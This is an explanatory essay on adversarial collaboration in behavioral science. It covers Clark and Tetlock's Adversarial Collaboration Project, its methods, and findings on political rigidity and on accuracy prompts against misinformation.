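# Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and the revival of adversarial collaboration in behavioral science

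## What is adversarial collaboration, and why did Clark and Tetlock say behavioral science needs it?

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with conflicting views design and run a study together to test the point on which they disagree, then publish it as one joint paper. Opponents in a scientific dispute usually work separately, with their own colleagues and methods, and respond to each other through published critiques, contrary findings and replies. Psychologists and economists have carried out adversarial collaborations since the 1980s, but seldom. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) report that their literature search in spring 2022 found 18 projects, including two that were still unfinished and one whose members had given up on a joint paper.

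Cory Clark, a behavioral scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for studying how well experts forecast political events, have campaigned since 2021 to make adversarial collaboration common practice. Their group at the University of Pennsylvania, the Adversarial Collaboration Project, defines the method by three commitments. The adversaries make a good-faith effort to state each other's position, so that each side feels fairly described. They design a test that both accept as fair and that both agree, before seeing any data, could change their minds. They then publish the result together, whichever side it favors.

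The second commitment matters most, because a side that can dismiss every possible result isn't testing its view. Clark speaks of "conditions of falsifiability". She told Berger (2022), in *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*, that each participant has to name a result that would lead them to modify their view at least slightly. Many collaborations also bring in a neutral moderator (some authors say "arbiter"), who settles disputes and keeps the work moving.

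### From goal setting to "angry science"

The earliest well-known case dates from 1988. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite results on whether it matters if people help set their own goals, so they designed experiments together to find out why, with Edwin Locke as the third author. Their paper did not start a movement, and Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) later presented adversarial collaboration as a new method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. Locke wrote to them, and within months they printed an *Erratum* (2001) conceding that the method, "though good, is not new".

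The 2001 paper shows what the method can turn up. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had given people a sketch of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This breaks a rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and so the first description can't be more probable than the second. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge by resemblance, and that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

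Ralph Hertwig held that the error disappears when the question asks for frequencies ("of 100 people like Linda, how many are...?"). Where it seemed to persist, he suspected that the cause was the word "and", which in ordinary English can mean a union, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", which covers everyone who is either. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to rule out that reading. Kahneman accepted the wording and predicted that the error would persist. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated each category, so nobody could compare the two directly. The experiments differed in the number of unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers, that each student also had to estimate.

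| Experiment | Filler categories | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 (Hertwig's proposal) | none | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 (Kahneman's proposal) | five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

*Average estimates, out of 100 people like Linda.*

Hertwig's wording removed the error when there were no fillers but made no difference when there were. None of the three had expected this. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed at the end, but each conceded a limit to his own claim. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study with 1,032 participants. They report in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* that the Linda results again showed the error and fitted Tversky and Kahneman's account.

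Mellers and colleagues also published a protocol, which later projects have borrowed from. The arbiter records in advance each side's predictions and how it would interpret an unwelcome result, so that nobody can misremember them. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more. All participants sign the article, and if they still disagree, they write separate discussions of a fixed length. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one participant if the other withdraws.

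Kahneman favored adversarial collaboration partly out of disgust with ordinary academic controversy. In *Experiences of Collaborative Research* (2003) he called controversy a waste of effort and wrote that "doing angry science is a demeaning experience". He wanted journal editors to require critics and their targets to explore their differences constructively before an exchange was printed. In a later lecture for the website Edge, *Adversarial Collaboration*, he said most critiques are useless because the critic caricatures the opposing position, refutes the weakest argument in the caricature and declares the whole position destroyed.

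### How Clark and Tetlock came to the method

Clark came to adversarial collaboration through research on bias among scientists. Her slides for a 2022 talk, *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, open with the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. She then cites studies in which scientists' prior beliefs and politics affected how they rated other people's research, and others in which researchers bent methods and analyses toward the conclusions they preferred. Clark says that in a traditional dispute, the two scholars become enemies and "die convinced of their own accuracy".

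Clark and Tetlock met in January 2021 on a conference panel about political bias in psychology, a subject each had worked on separately. Tetlock had already written a commentary on one of her papers, in which he recommended adversarial collaboration as a check on such bias. According to Berger, he had promoted adversarial collaboration for years without taking part in one. That summer the two discussed ways to improve how science finds the truth. Tetlock suggested going deeper into adversarial collaboration, and Clark took it up.

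Part of their diagnosis is political. They hold that social scientists are too alike in ideology, which has shielded weak ideas from hard scrutiny and contributed to the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings fail to recur when other laboratories repeat the studies. But their main argument would apply just as well to a field without politics, as the dispute over Linda suggests.

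### The argument of "Keep your enemies close"

Clark and Tetlock set out the case with Thomas Costello and Gregory Mitchell in *Keep your enemies close* (2022). They begin by noting that nobody can observe prejudice or happiness directly, so a behavioral scientist has to choose an operationalization, the concrete task or questionnaire that will stand for the concept. Few rules constrain this choice. They grant that this freedom helps people invent clever experiments, but it also lets a researcher choose a definition under which a favored theory is unlikely to fail.

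Clark and Tetlock then turn to the open-science reforms that followed the replication crisis. The best known is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they see the data. This prevents them from trying twenty analyses and reporting only the one that worked, but they can still choose an unfair measure as long as they announce it in advance.

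A hypothetical example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that psychologists accept ten measures of some trait, and that two groups of people differ on five of them but not the other five. Laboratory A believes that the groups differ, preregisters a study using one of the first five measures, and finds a difference. Laboratory B believes that they don't, preregisters a study using one of the other five, and finds none. A third team replicates both results. Everyone has followed the rules, yet the literature now contains contradictory claims about whether the groups differ in the trait. Even if the two laboratories had chosen their measures at random, they would have gotten opposite results half the time. Conflict is more likely when laboratories know the measures and have a theory to defend, because they don't choose at random.

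Researchers can introduce this bias without cheating. Kahneman also thought it arose when researchers consider possible experiments, because they intuitively favor the ones likely to support their view. In his own dispute with Hertwig, for example, if Hertwig alone had run the experiment without fillers and Kahneman alone had run the one with five, each would have published a confirmation of his own view.

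Now suppose A and B work together. Neither will accept the other's favorite measure as the only test, so they have to find one that both consider fair or use several. If they use all ten, the finding is "five out of ten", which neither would have reported alone. The obvious next question is what sets the first five apart from the rest.

Isch and colleagues list such contradictions in published research. Some researchers find that people overestimate their abilities, while others find that people underestimate them. One group found that "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, have a small to medium effect. Another group used the same data with different assumptions and found no effect. Isch and colleagues suspect that some of these conflicts are illusions, because the two sides use the same word differently without checking that they mean the same thing.

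*Keep your enemies close* argues that such contradictions can last for decades because of scholars' incentives. Scholars too often do "performative research to score points" and avoid each other's best arguments. Because individual researchers tend to be reluctant to work with an opponent, the four authors want adversarial collaboration built into peer review.

This argument is right, almost by definition, that preregistration leaves researchers free to choose their measures. But its claim that an adversary will repair the damage is a prediction that could fail. Two opponents may share a blind spot or compromise on a measure that captures neither side's concept well.

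### What the other reforms leave open

Registered reports go further than preregistration because a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the results exist, so reviewers can object to a measure while it can still be changed. But the reviewers may not include anyone who holds the opposing view. Ceci, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial collaboration*, treat registered reports and adversarial collaboration as complementary. Adversaries make it more likely that the registered plan is a fair test, and registration stops them from quibbling afterwards about what they had predicted.

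In many-analyst studies, several teams analyze the same data independently. Their answers often diverge, which shows how far a published estimate can depend on the analyst. But the teams usually receive existing data, with the measure already chosen, and they don't have to reconcile their answers. A "red team", whose members look for errors in a project while it is under way, is closer to an adversarial collaboration. But red-team members play devil's advocate, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (2023), a review of the reforms, while the adversaries in an adversarial collaboration believe the competing theory.

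The most ambitious rival is integrative experiment design. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) take up the psychologist Allen Newell's 1973 complaint that psychologists run one experiment after another without accumulating general knowledge. Their example is a century of research on whether groups outperform the same number of people working alone. Some studies find that groups do better because members share information and correct errors, while others find that groups do worse because members loaf or quarrel. The experiments differed in task, group size, incentives and participants, and nobody recorded those differences in a way that would make the results comparable. They propose mapping all these dimensions explicitly as a "design space", in which every possible experiment is a point, then sampling many points and looking for theories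 that predict the whole pattern of results. In the constructed example above, such a team would aim to sample across all ten measures.

Clark and Tetlock like integrative design but doubt that a team of like-minded people would draw an honest map. They made this objection with two co-authors in *Assume a can opener* (Clark, Isch and colleagues, 2024). The title comes from a joke about an economist on a desert island who proposes to open a can of food by first assuming a can opener. Clark and her co-authors say integrative design assumes a community of disinterested scientists, whereas in practice researchers leave out variables that threaten their own published work, and whole fields avoid certain hypotheses. Their examples include genetic explanations of educational attainment and results that cast doubt on the benefits of demographic diversity in teams.

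Their "friendly amendment" is to staff these projects with adversaries from several or even dozens of competing perspectives. Each camp would add the conditions under which its theory does best, and the camps would remove conditions that some of them consider fatally flawed, which keeps the set of conditions small enough to study. Clark and colleagues think the validity crisis does more damage to the field's credibility than the replication crisis does. In the validity crisis, nobody can reconcile contradictory claims because each team uses different methods.

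They do not discuss the risk that a camp with the power to strike things out will claim to find a fatal flaw in whichever measure embarrasses it. Tsvetkova (2024), in *Experiment commensurability does not necessitate research consolidation*, supports making experiments more comparable but has reservations about large teams. She thinks diversity and adversarial debate depend on researchers who work independently. If she is right, bringing every camp into one project could reduce the disagreement that the amendment is meant to use.

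### Severe tests

In their 2024 paper, Stephen Ceci, Clark, Lee Jussim and Wendy Williams listed 60 debates that they thought adversarial collaborations could help with. Clark called the list a drop in the bucket compared with the potentially millions of papers that contradict other papers. The four restated their case for general readers in *Teams of Rivals* (2025), an *American Scientist* article. There they added the term "viewpoint bubbles" for a problem that open science doesn't address. A team can preregister everything and share all its data without including anyone who would propose a rival hypothesis or try to falsify the favored one.

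They also borrowed the idea of a severe test from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, who replied on her blog. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, Mayo (2025) says a claim passes a severe test only if the data fit it and the test would probably have exposed the claim's flaws had it been false. Data that are more probable if the claim is true than if it is false are not enough, because a selective researcher can find such data for almost any claim.

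By her criterion, Laboratory A's narrow claim in the example of the ten measures, that the groups differ on the measure it used, passed a severe test. Its broad claim, that the groups differ in the trait, did not, because A would have obtained the same result whatever the other nine measures showed.

Mayo agrees that open science needs to be accompanied by adversarial collaboration, and she invited three Bayesian critics of her account of severity to join her in one. She values such collaboration less for getting the disputants to agree than for showing people who have to rely on research for policy how fragile a claim is.

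Many of the disputes named in *Teams of Rivals* are politically charged, such as those over implicit bias, racism in policing, gender-affirming care, and the predictive value of standardized tests. Tetlock has been more cautious than Clark about such topics. He told Berger that the parties may hold asymmetric standards of proof, fearing one kind of error more than the other and changing their criteria when it suits them. He called that a moral commitment rather than a scientific one, and said he was not sure how to get past it.

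### Jussim's dissent

Jussim, a social psychologist, supports adversarial collaboration and has taken part in several. He rejects Kahneman's view that published controversy is a waste of effort. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, an online exchange with Clark and the psychologist Chris Ferguson, he argues that researchers should try to correct the record, and that a new study is sometimes the wrong way to do it.

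Jussim's example is a review of research on political conservatism by John Jost and colleagues. He says later studies refuted some of its claims, as Kahneman would have wanted, but no experiment could test some of the others. Jost and colleagues wrote that conservatives "rationalize" inequality, while the studies behind the review showed only that conservatives accept inequality more readily. They also suggested that Stalin and Castro could count as conservatives, because both men tried to hold on to power once they had it. Jussim objects that this definition would make any leftist who gains power and tries to keep it a conservative. Data cannot settle that objection, so someone has to point out that the definition is bad.

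Joint work can do some of this. Heyman, Moors and Rabagliati (2020), in *The benefits of adversarial collaboration for commentaries*, propose that critics and original authors draft a consensus statement together instead of the usual attack and reply. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a five-step template for disputes that experiments cannot readily resolve, which its coauthors developed while arguing with each other about the foundations of physics. But both proposals need the other side's consent, unlike a published criticism. Kahneman once suggested a collaboration to two friends who had written an aggressive comment on his work. They turned him down at first, and one of them said that a controversy would be more interesting.

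## How does the Pennsylvania project run a collaboration, and how do journals handle the result?

Few researchers invite an opponent to work with them, so Clark and Tetlock set up the Adversarial Collaboration Project to send the invitations. The Project grew out of their talks in the summer of 2021 and belongs to the University of Pennsylvania's School of Arts and Sciences. Clark directs it. In Times Higher Education's *'Adversarial collaboration' makes feuding scholars work together* (2023), she said social scientists don't usually look for ideological opponents to work with, but many agree enthusiastically when the Project asks.

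The Adversarial Collaboration Project concentrates on policy-relevant disputes in which both sides are entrenched. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funds it, says the project plans to start with high-profile scholars and disputes, hoping the results will be among the "most talked-about" in social science this decade. That plan helps explain why so many of the studies concern politics, misinformation or race. The foundation also supported Isch and colleagues' survey of participants, as did the Institute for Humane Studies, a classical-liberal nonprofit.

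According to Berger, the Project was running 10 studies in July 2022, with several dozen researchers from about 30 institutions. By September 2023, Clark's team had facilitated about 15 collaborations.

The Project also gives a small prize, the Brian Labatte Open-minded Early Career Researchers Award. The call for the 2024 award, in the Adversarial Collaboration Project's *Announcements* (2023), offered a pair or small team up to $5,000 to collect data. It was open to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and exceptional undergraduates. Applicants had to describe both sides of their dispute in a letter of about a page and be willing to preregister opposing predictions. The 2023 award went to Maximilian Primbs and Paul Connor, who are testing the theory that implicit bias reflects places and situations more than individuals. Shauna Bowes and Jonah Koetke won the 2024 award for a study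 of whether too much intellectual humility makes people receptive to conspiracy theories.

In December 2025 the Adversarial Collaboration Project's *Research* page listed nine primary collaborations, two of them published.

| Question | Researchers | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Do accuracy nudges reduce the sharing of misinformation across the political spectrum? | 5 | Published in *Psychological Science* |
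| Is there systematic censorship in social science? | 11 | Published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* |
| Is political ideology related to belief updating? | 5 | Under review, preprint available |
| Does implicit racial bias predict racial discrimination? | 10 | Registered report under review |
| Do analysts affect the findings of social science? | 7 | Analysis plan preregistered |
| Is reasoning socially motivated? | 6 | In progress |
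| Is psychological science politically biased? | 6 | In progress |
| Do findings on "person-centered" moral judgment replicate, and hold across cultures? | 6 | In progress |
| Do partisan motives drive the sharing of misinformation? | 4 | In progress |

Gordon Pennycook, David Rand, Eric Uhlmann and Jay Van Bavel are each on three of these nine teams. Either researchers who try the method choose to use it again, or the Project has found few people willing to try it.

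The same page lists eight related or funded projects. Two are the prizewinning studies. The other six are about who can predict research results, whether priming effects (the influence of subtle cues on behavior) replicate, what intelligence is, whether overconfidence is a psychological trait, how religion affects sexual and gender minorities, and how Latino Americans respond to politicians and organizations that use "Latinx", "Latine" or "Latino/a".

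The work is slow. Two studies mentioned in Berger's article, on political bias in psychology and on socially motivated reasoning, were still in progress more than three years later. The study of implicit racial bias, also under way in 2022, seems to have been published in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior*, describes an adversarial collaboration on this question in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. It is probably the Project's study, since its lead author, Jordan Axt, and Uhlmann both belong to the Project's team.

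It is less clear whether the Project is taking on new disputes. The newest entry in the Adversarial Collaboration Project's *Announcements* (2025) is a January 2025 message congratulating Bowes and Koetke. Clark now has a post at New College of Florida, but her biography there still describes her as the Project's executive director.

### From choosing an opponent to writing the paper

Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026), a guide from a group that promotes viewpoint diversity in universities, recommends adversarial collaboration for empirical questions and falsifiable ideas. The method is likely to help less when people disagree about values or what counts as valid evidence.

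Clark's 2022 slides give a rough order of steps for a suitable dispute. The most detailed advice on how to carry them out comes from the 29 participants whom Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed, three of whom had been moderators. All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, so nobody knows whether the collaborations that collapsed had followed this advice.

Clark's slides begin with the choice of adversary, because a bad match can ruin the project. Participants recommended looking for someone respectful, curious and willing to learn. In the online exchange with Jussim and Clark, Ferguson said the collaborations he had joined worked best among people who like each other and don't mind being wrong. But a researcher who picks only agreeable opponents may leave out those who hold the rival view most firmly, whose objections the study most needs to withstand. When a camp's leaders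 refuse to take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting one of the leaders' less central collaborators. That person can represent the camp's view, but the leaders are not committed to accepting the result.

Participants also advised mixing senior and junior researchers. Senior researchers have a stake in the theory and make sure the study represents it fairly. Junior researchers are often less attached to it, so they can help settle conflicts and are well placed to analyze the data. The mix can be uncomfortable. One participant felt anxious at the start because the coauthor who had started the project was "roughly 10 times more accomplished".

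The adversaries then need a moderator whom both sides trust. Without one, an argument over design can halt the work, or the project can lapse because busy people stop answering. Moderators told Isch and colleagues that they paused meetings when tempers rose, negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads and followed up on deadlines. One also analyzed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that she could not favor either side even by accident.

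Clark has acted as the neutral party in the Project's own studies. Tetlock told Berger that ideally a powerful central authority could press the parties to be reasonable, but that Clark had so far been "a gentle diplomat" who relied on persuasion. The protocol of Mellers and colleagues gives the arbiter more power. Clark may be neutral between the adversaries, but she favors adversarial collaboration and has an interest in seeing the projects succeed.

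With a moderator in place, the group defines the disagreement and keeps rewriting the definition until everyone accepts it. Otherwise the adversaries may test a caricature of someone's view, or find out after the study that they meant different things by the same word. They also have to choose measures, which can take a long time. Clark told *Times Higher Education* about a study of whether conservatives are more closed-minded than liberals, which paired a more conservative researcher with more liberal ones. The team concluded that the usual scales had been designed to make conservatives look more authoritarian, and discarded all but one of the 50 available tests.

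Axt's team dealt with the same problem by using many measures. Its members disagreed about whether implicit bias tests, most of which measure how quickly people react to Black and White faces, can predict discrimination. They gave 2,114 White Americans four of these tests, five questionnaires about racial attitudes and four tasks that gave participants a chance to discriminate. With so many measures, neither side could easily blame an unwelcome result on one bad test.

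Before anyone collects data, each side names the result that would count against its view. Participants urged others to write everything down, including "conditional beliefs", or what each person would conclude from each possible result. Some teams signed agreements that served "almost as a contract". In one project, everyone promised to go ahead with the paper whichever model the data supported, so the losing side could not suppress it.

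Adversaries can easily forget to plan for a null result. One participant thought that nobody in the project had changed their mind, because the results were not statistically significant in either direction. To learn from such a result, the two sides have to decide beforehand how small an effect counts as no effect, and recruit enough people to detect anything larger.

The team then preregisters its methods and analyses. Clark considers this especially important because adversarial collaborations are more likely to derail than ordinary projects. But preregistration can't make up for an oversight. One participant said of a finished project, "We should have measured this (but didn't)". Clark therefore also tells adversaries to be flexible. In the study of socially motivated reasoning, for example, the first experiment partly supported each side, so the team began to design a second.

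Clark said that having an adversary on the team stops anyone from running 120 analyses and publishing a fraction of them. One team gave the analysis to a neutral coauthor. Another option is a multiverse analysis, in which the team runs every reasonable version of the analysis and reports how much the result depends on the choices between them.

The adversaries may still disagree about what the results mean, and the joint paper can say so. One participant's team left "areas of open disagreement" in the published text. Another participant recommended asking an independent third party to contribute a separate viewpoint. Readers can then see what is still in dispute, which a vague compromise would hide.

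### What journals do now and what reformers want

Journals publish finished adversarial collaborations and let authors label them as such, without having to treat adversaries differently from other authors. Of the 17 papers that Isch and colleagues list, 12 have "adversarial collaboration" in the title, although Isch and colleagues searched for that phrase. Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams used the label for a review of existing research, which the Association for Psychological Science discusses in *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science*. Adversaries can also use registered reports, which many journals already offer, as the Project did for its study of implicit bias.

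*Nature* endorsed adversarial collaboration in a May 2025 editorial, *Make science more collegial*. The editorial described a collaboration between rival researchers on how people's facial expressions influence the emotions they feel, and called for a revival of collegiality. The endorsement may raise the method's standing, but an editorial does not set submission policy.

Reformers want journals to take a more active part. Kahneman thought editors could easily bring critics and their targets together before printing an exchange, but Clark pointed out 21 years later that such procedures were still rare. She wants publishers, editors, employers and funders to reward researchers who collaborate with the people they contradict, and *Keep your enemies close* proposes making such work part of peer review. Isch and colleagues propose that journals or conferences look for conflicting findings and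 assemble the teams. At present, opponents come together largely by luck. One project in their survey began as a bet between colleagues, and another when a critic suggested joint research instead of writing a comment.

Ferguson doubts editors could compel much of this. He said scholars in many fields have worked hard to destroy each other, and called it a "fantasy" that they would want to spend several years under the stress of working together. He also thinks hostile exchanges attract readers, and says editors have largely confirmed this to him. If so, journals have a reason to keep printing them.

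A joint commentary demands less than a joint study, because the opponents only have to write a short text together. In *The benefits of adversarial collaboration for commentaries*, Heyman, Moors and Rabagliati explain that readers learn little from the usual comment and reply. Editors often decide case by case whether the criticized authors may review the comment. If no reply appears, readers can't tell whether those authors conceded the point, chose not to answer or wrote a reply that the journal rejected. A joint commentary would state where the two sides agree, where they don't and, ideally, which experiment could decide between them.

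The three had already published a commentary of this kind in *Psychological Science* the same year, and they cite another that the journal printed in 2014. They worry that an early-career researcher might hold back valid criticism when writing with an eminent professor. To prevent this, they want the editor, or an impartial expert the editor appoints, to arbitrate.

Isch and colleagues also recommend combining adversarial collaboration with registered reports, because reviewers may find the resulting papers dull. Scientists are rewarded for big, surprising findings, while adversaries tend to report that each side was right under some conditions. In a registered report, the journal accepts the plan in advance and can't later reject the paper for being dull, so long as the team follows the plan. This protection starts only when a journal accepts the plan, which can take years.

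### The long road of a hiring study

In 2012 Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues published an experiment in *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. They asked 127 science faculty to assess an applicant for a laboratory manager job. The faculty saw the same application under the name John or Jennifer. They rated John as more competent and more hireable, and offered him more mentoring and a higher salary. Researchers have cited the study thousands of times.

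Nathan Honeycutt, Neil Lewis, Akeela Careem and Lee Jussim planned to repeat the original study with a much larger sample. Honeycutt and Jussim expected the replication to fail. Lewis and Careem thought the result more likely to hold up, though probably with a smaller effect. This was a mild form of adversarial collaboration, since both sides expected less bias than the original researchers had found, and none of those researchers joined the team.

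They first proposed the replication to *Nature*, which rejected it in 2019. Jussim later published extracts from the reviews, and said that one reviewer held that the study could not be replicated and the other three that it should not be. The extracts from those three are more varied than his summary. One reviewer thought a replication would need an interdisciplinary team like the original one. Another said the study should "sure" be replicated but found the case for doing so unconvincing. The third objected that a single pair of names can't support general conclusions about gender.

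Jussim replies that the original study had the same weakness and that the new one would no longer be a close replication if it used different names. He is right, but the weakness still limits what either study can show. In the passages he quotes, the reviewers object to the replication itself and don't mention the mix of views on the team, so the rejection is poor evidence of how journals regard adversarial collaboration.

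*PNAS* also rejected the proposal. *Meta-Psychology*, a journal devoted to improving the rigor of psychological research, then provisionally accepted it as a registered replication report. The team ran three experiments with more than 1,100 faculty. *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?* reports that these showed a bias in favor of women, smaller than the original study's bias in favor of men. Jussim writes in *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring* that the journal had accepted the finished paper by July 2025. Jussim's *Vita* (2025) still listed the paper as in press in mid-November, six years after *Nature* rejected the proposal.

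## What did the finished collaborations find?

The finished collaborations mostly found small effects, which rarely gave either side a clear win. Two of them, on political rigidity and on misinformation, show in detail how adversaries reach such a result and what they still dispute.

### Are conservatives more rigid than liberals?

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether conservatives think less flexibly than liberals. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...*, tested three hypotheses:

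- **Rigidity of the right:** conservatism stems from inflexible thinking and a need for certainty, so conservatives are more rigid.
- **Symmetry:** people in every political group resist information that threatens the group, so left and right are about equally rigid.
- **Rigidity of extremes:** people at both ends of the spectrum are more rigid than moderates, because extreme ideologies offer simple and certain answers.

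Either the right and the left are equally rigid, which is the symmetry view, or one is more rigid than the other. Extremists could be more rigid than moderates in either case. The team included researchers who had published work supporting each hypothesis. The paper cites Clark's earlier articles for the symmetry view, so she was not neutral. A moderator who had not published first-authored work on any side analyzed the data.

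Earlier researchers had measured rigidity in very different ways, so the adversaries began by listing the measures in use. They found 44, including measures of authoritarianism, need for closure and confirmation bias. Each adversary independently rated every measure, estimating how strongly it would correlate with conservatism, how well it captured rigidity and whether it also measured something else, such as ideology itself. Then they met to compare ratings. Belief updating, or how far people shift their beliefs toward evidence they are shown, was the only measure that satisfied everyone.

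Each adversary had a veto, and Bowes and colleagues admit that the process was subjective. But earlier researchers had also chosen their measures subjectively, usually without an opponent's input.

The team next needed political claims that would not favor one side. They wrote 26 pairs of opposing statements, each with at least some empirical support. Then 2,012 Americans rated how accurate the statements were and how much they trusted various sources, from Johns Hopkins University to a football player. The team looked for pairs in which conservatives found one statement more accurate and liberals the other, so that the two biases would roughly cancel out. They also looked for sources that both groups trusted about equally. The adversaries then kept only the pairs and sources that all of them considered fair.

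In one of the four surviving pairs, the pro-left statement was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the pro-right statement was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Another pair concerned Republicans' intolerance of other ethnic groups and Democrats' intolerance of other political opinions.

In the main studies, participants rated the accuracy of one statement from each pair on a scale of 0 to 100. After each rating, they read evidence supporting the statement, such as a sentence reporting that researchers at a named university had found it true, and rated the statement again. The score was how many points the rating moved toward the evidence, and a low score counted as rigidity. The second study presented the evidence as a blog post and recruited extra people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative. It used only three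 pairs because a computer error had dropped the fourth.

Across the two studies, 6,181 people supplied usable data. On each topic, most of them moved toward the evidence. Conservatives moved slightly less than liberals:

| | Conservatives | Liberals | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 17.7 points (1,196 people) | 20.4 points (835 people) | 0.11 |
| Study 2 | 12.8 points (1,114 people) | 14.7 points (2,263 people) | 0.10 |
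| Both together | 15.4 points (2,310 people) | 16.2 points (3,098 people) | 0.05 |

*Average movement toward the evidence. The combined averages follow from the figures for the two studies.*

The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. With a *d* of 0.05, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time.

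The combined difference is only half as large as the difference in either study, probably because both groups moved further in Study 1, where conservatives were the majority, than in Study 2, where liberals outnumbered them two to one. Pooling the scores therefore raises the conservatives' average relative to the liberals'. The separate studies are a better guide, and they give a figure of about 53%, which is still close to 50%.

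In the paper's main regressions, including a combined one that allowed for differences between the studies, people who placed themselves further to the right updated slightly less, but people who held conservative views on specific issues did not. Extremism mattered a little more. Its average slope in Study 2 was about 0.07, so a person at either end of the scale moved roughly 3.5 points less than someone in the middle. The far right was more rigid when people rated their general or social ideology, but the far left was more rigid when the team used attitudes on economic issues.

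### The missing threshold

The adversaries agreed on all these numbers but not on what they meant, partly because they had not decided in advance how large a difference would matter. Bowes and colleagues explain that they considered any cutoff arbitrary. They also could not borrow one from earlier research, because much of it used measures they had rejected, and their type of regression has no clear benchmark for effect size. They also wanted to interpret the results together after weighing all the evidence, and each researcher was free to state predictions in their own terms.

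This decision kept them from reaching a verdict. The symmetry thesis, as they tested it, predicted no relationship between conservatism and updating. In a sample of thousands, even a trivial relationship can be statistically significant, so the team needed to say how small a relationship would count as none. Without that threshold, each side could describe the same result in its own favor. Supporters of the rigidity-of-the-right thesis can point out that conservatives moved about 13% less than liberals in both studies, and supporters of symmetry can answer that the gap was two or three points on a scale from -100 to 100.

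The published conclusion accommodates both sides. The authors agree that if any group was especially rigid, it was the right, above all the far right, but that the effects were too small and inconsistent to have much practical use. They expect supporters of each hypothesis to find reasonably strong support in the data. The adversaries could have agreed on a cutoff that bound them all, even though any cutoff would have been arbitrary.

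The result also covers only one kind of rigidity, a reluctance to update beliefs. A person who shrugs off a single sentence about a university study may be sensibly cautious rather than rigid. The team could not tell whether earlier researchers found larger effects because their measures were biased or because those measures captured something that belief updating misses. Giving the discarded measures to the same participants would have helped to answer this, and Bowes and colleagues suggest a similar check for future research. *Political Psychology* published their paper in 2025.

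### Do accuracy prompts work on Republicans?

An accuracy prompt is a reminder to think about whether news is true. In a common version, people judge the accuracy of one headline before deciding which other headlines to share. Researchers then measure "sharing discernment", or how much more willing people are to share true headlines than false ones.

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who developed much of this research, report in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* that prompts raised discernment by 72% across 20 experiments. They found some signs of a weaker effect among Republicans, but these were robust only among people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, not in more representative samples.

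Sander van der Linden's group was more skeptical. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* replicated one of Pennycook's studies and found no detectable effect of the prompt on the first 701 participants, then a small one after the researchers added 882 more. In 2022 the group wrote to the editors of *Psychological Science* that prompts had "little to no effect" among Republicans. Pennycook told Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*, that this claim mattered because most research on misinformation in the United States concerns the right. If prompts failed with Republicans, using them on a large scale would be hard to justify.

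After exchanging letters, the original researchers and their critics analyzed the same data together. Pennycook, Rand and Cameron Martel were on one side, and van der Linden, Jay Van Bavel and Steve Rathje were on the other. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel et al., 2024) combined data from 21 experiments in which 27,828 participants saw real headlines laid out as Facebook posts and said whether they would share them.

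The teams could reasonably define a Republican by party, vote or ideology, exclude different participants, and look at any of five kinds of prompt, so they ran a preregistered multiverse analysis with 70 models. In all 70, prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives. This rules out the idea that prompts don't work for Republicans, at least when people say in a survey what they would share.

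The teams still disagree about whether prompts work less well for Republicans than for Democrats. The effect was significantly weaker among Republicans in half of the models. One team had chosen the single-headline prompt as the critical test, and the effect of that prompt was stronger among Democrats, though not under every definition of partisanship or every rule for excluding participants. The other team regarded all the models as critical, so it considered the even split ambiguous.

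Pennycook's account implies that van der Linden's team chose the single-headline test. He told Fleischman that the opposing group had mostly confirmed its hypothesis in the analyses it had named as central, but that it was "pretty ambiguous" whether the effect was really smaller for Republicans. Fleischman quotes nobody from van der Linden's side.

Fleischman's figures make a somewhat weaker effect among Republicans more likely than an equal one. Prompts cut the sharing of false headlines by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats, though the ranges overlap a good deal. The even split among the 70 models does not make the two possibilities equally likely, because the models reuse the same experiments and are not independent, and because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

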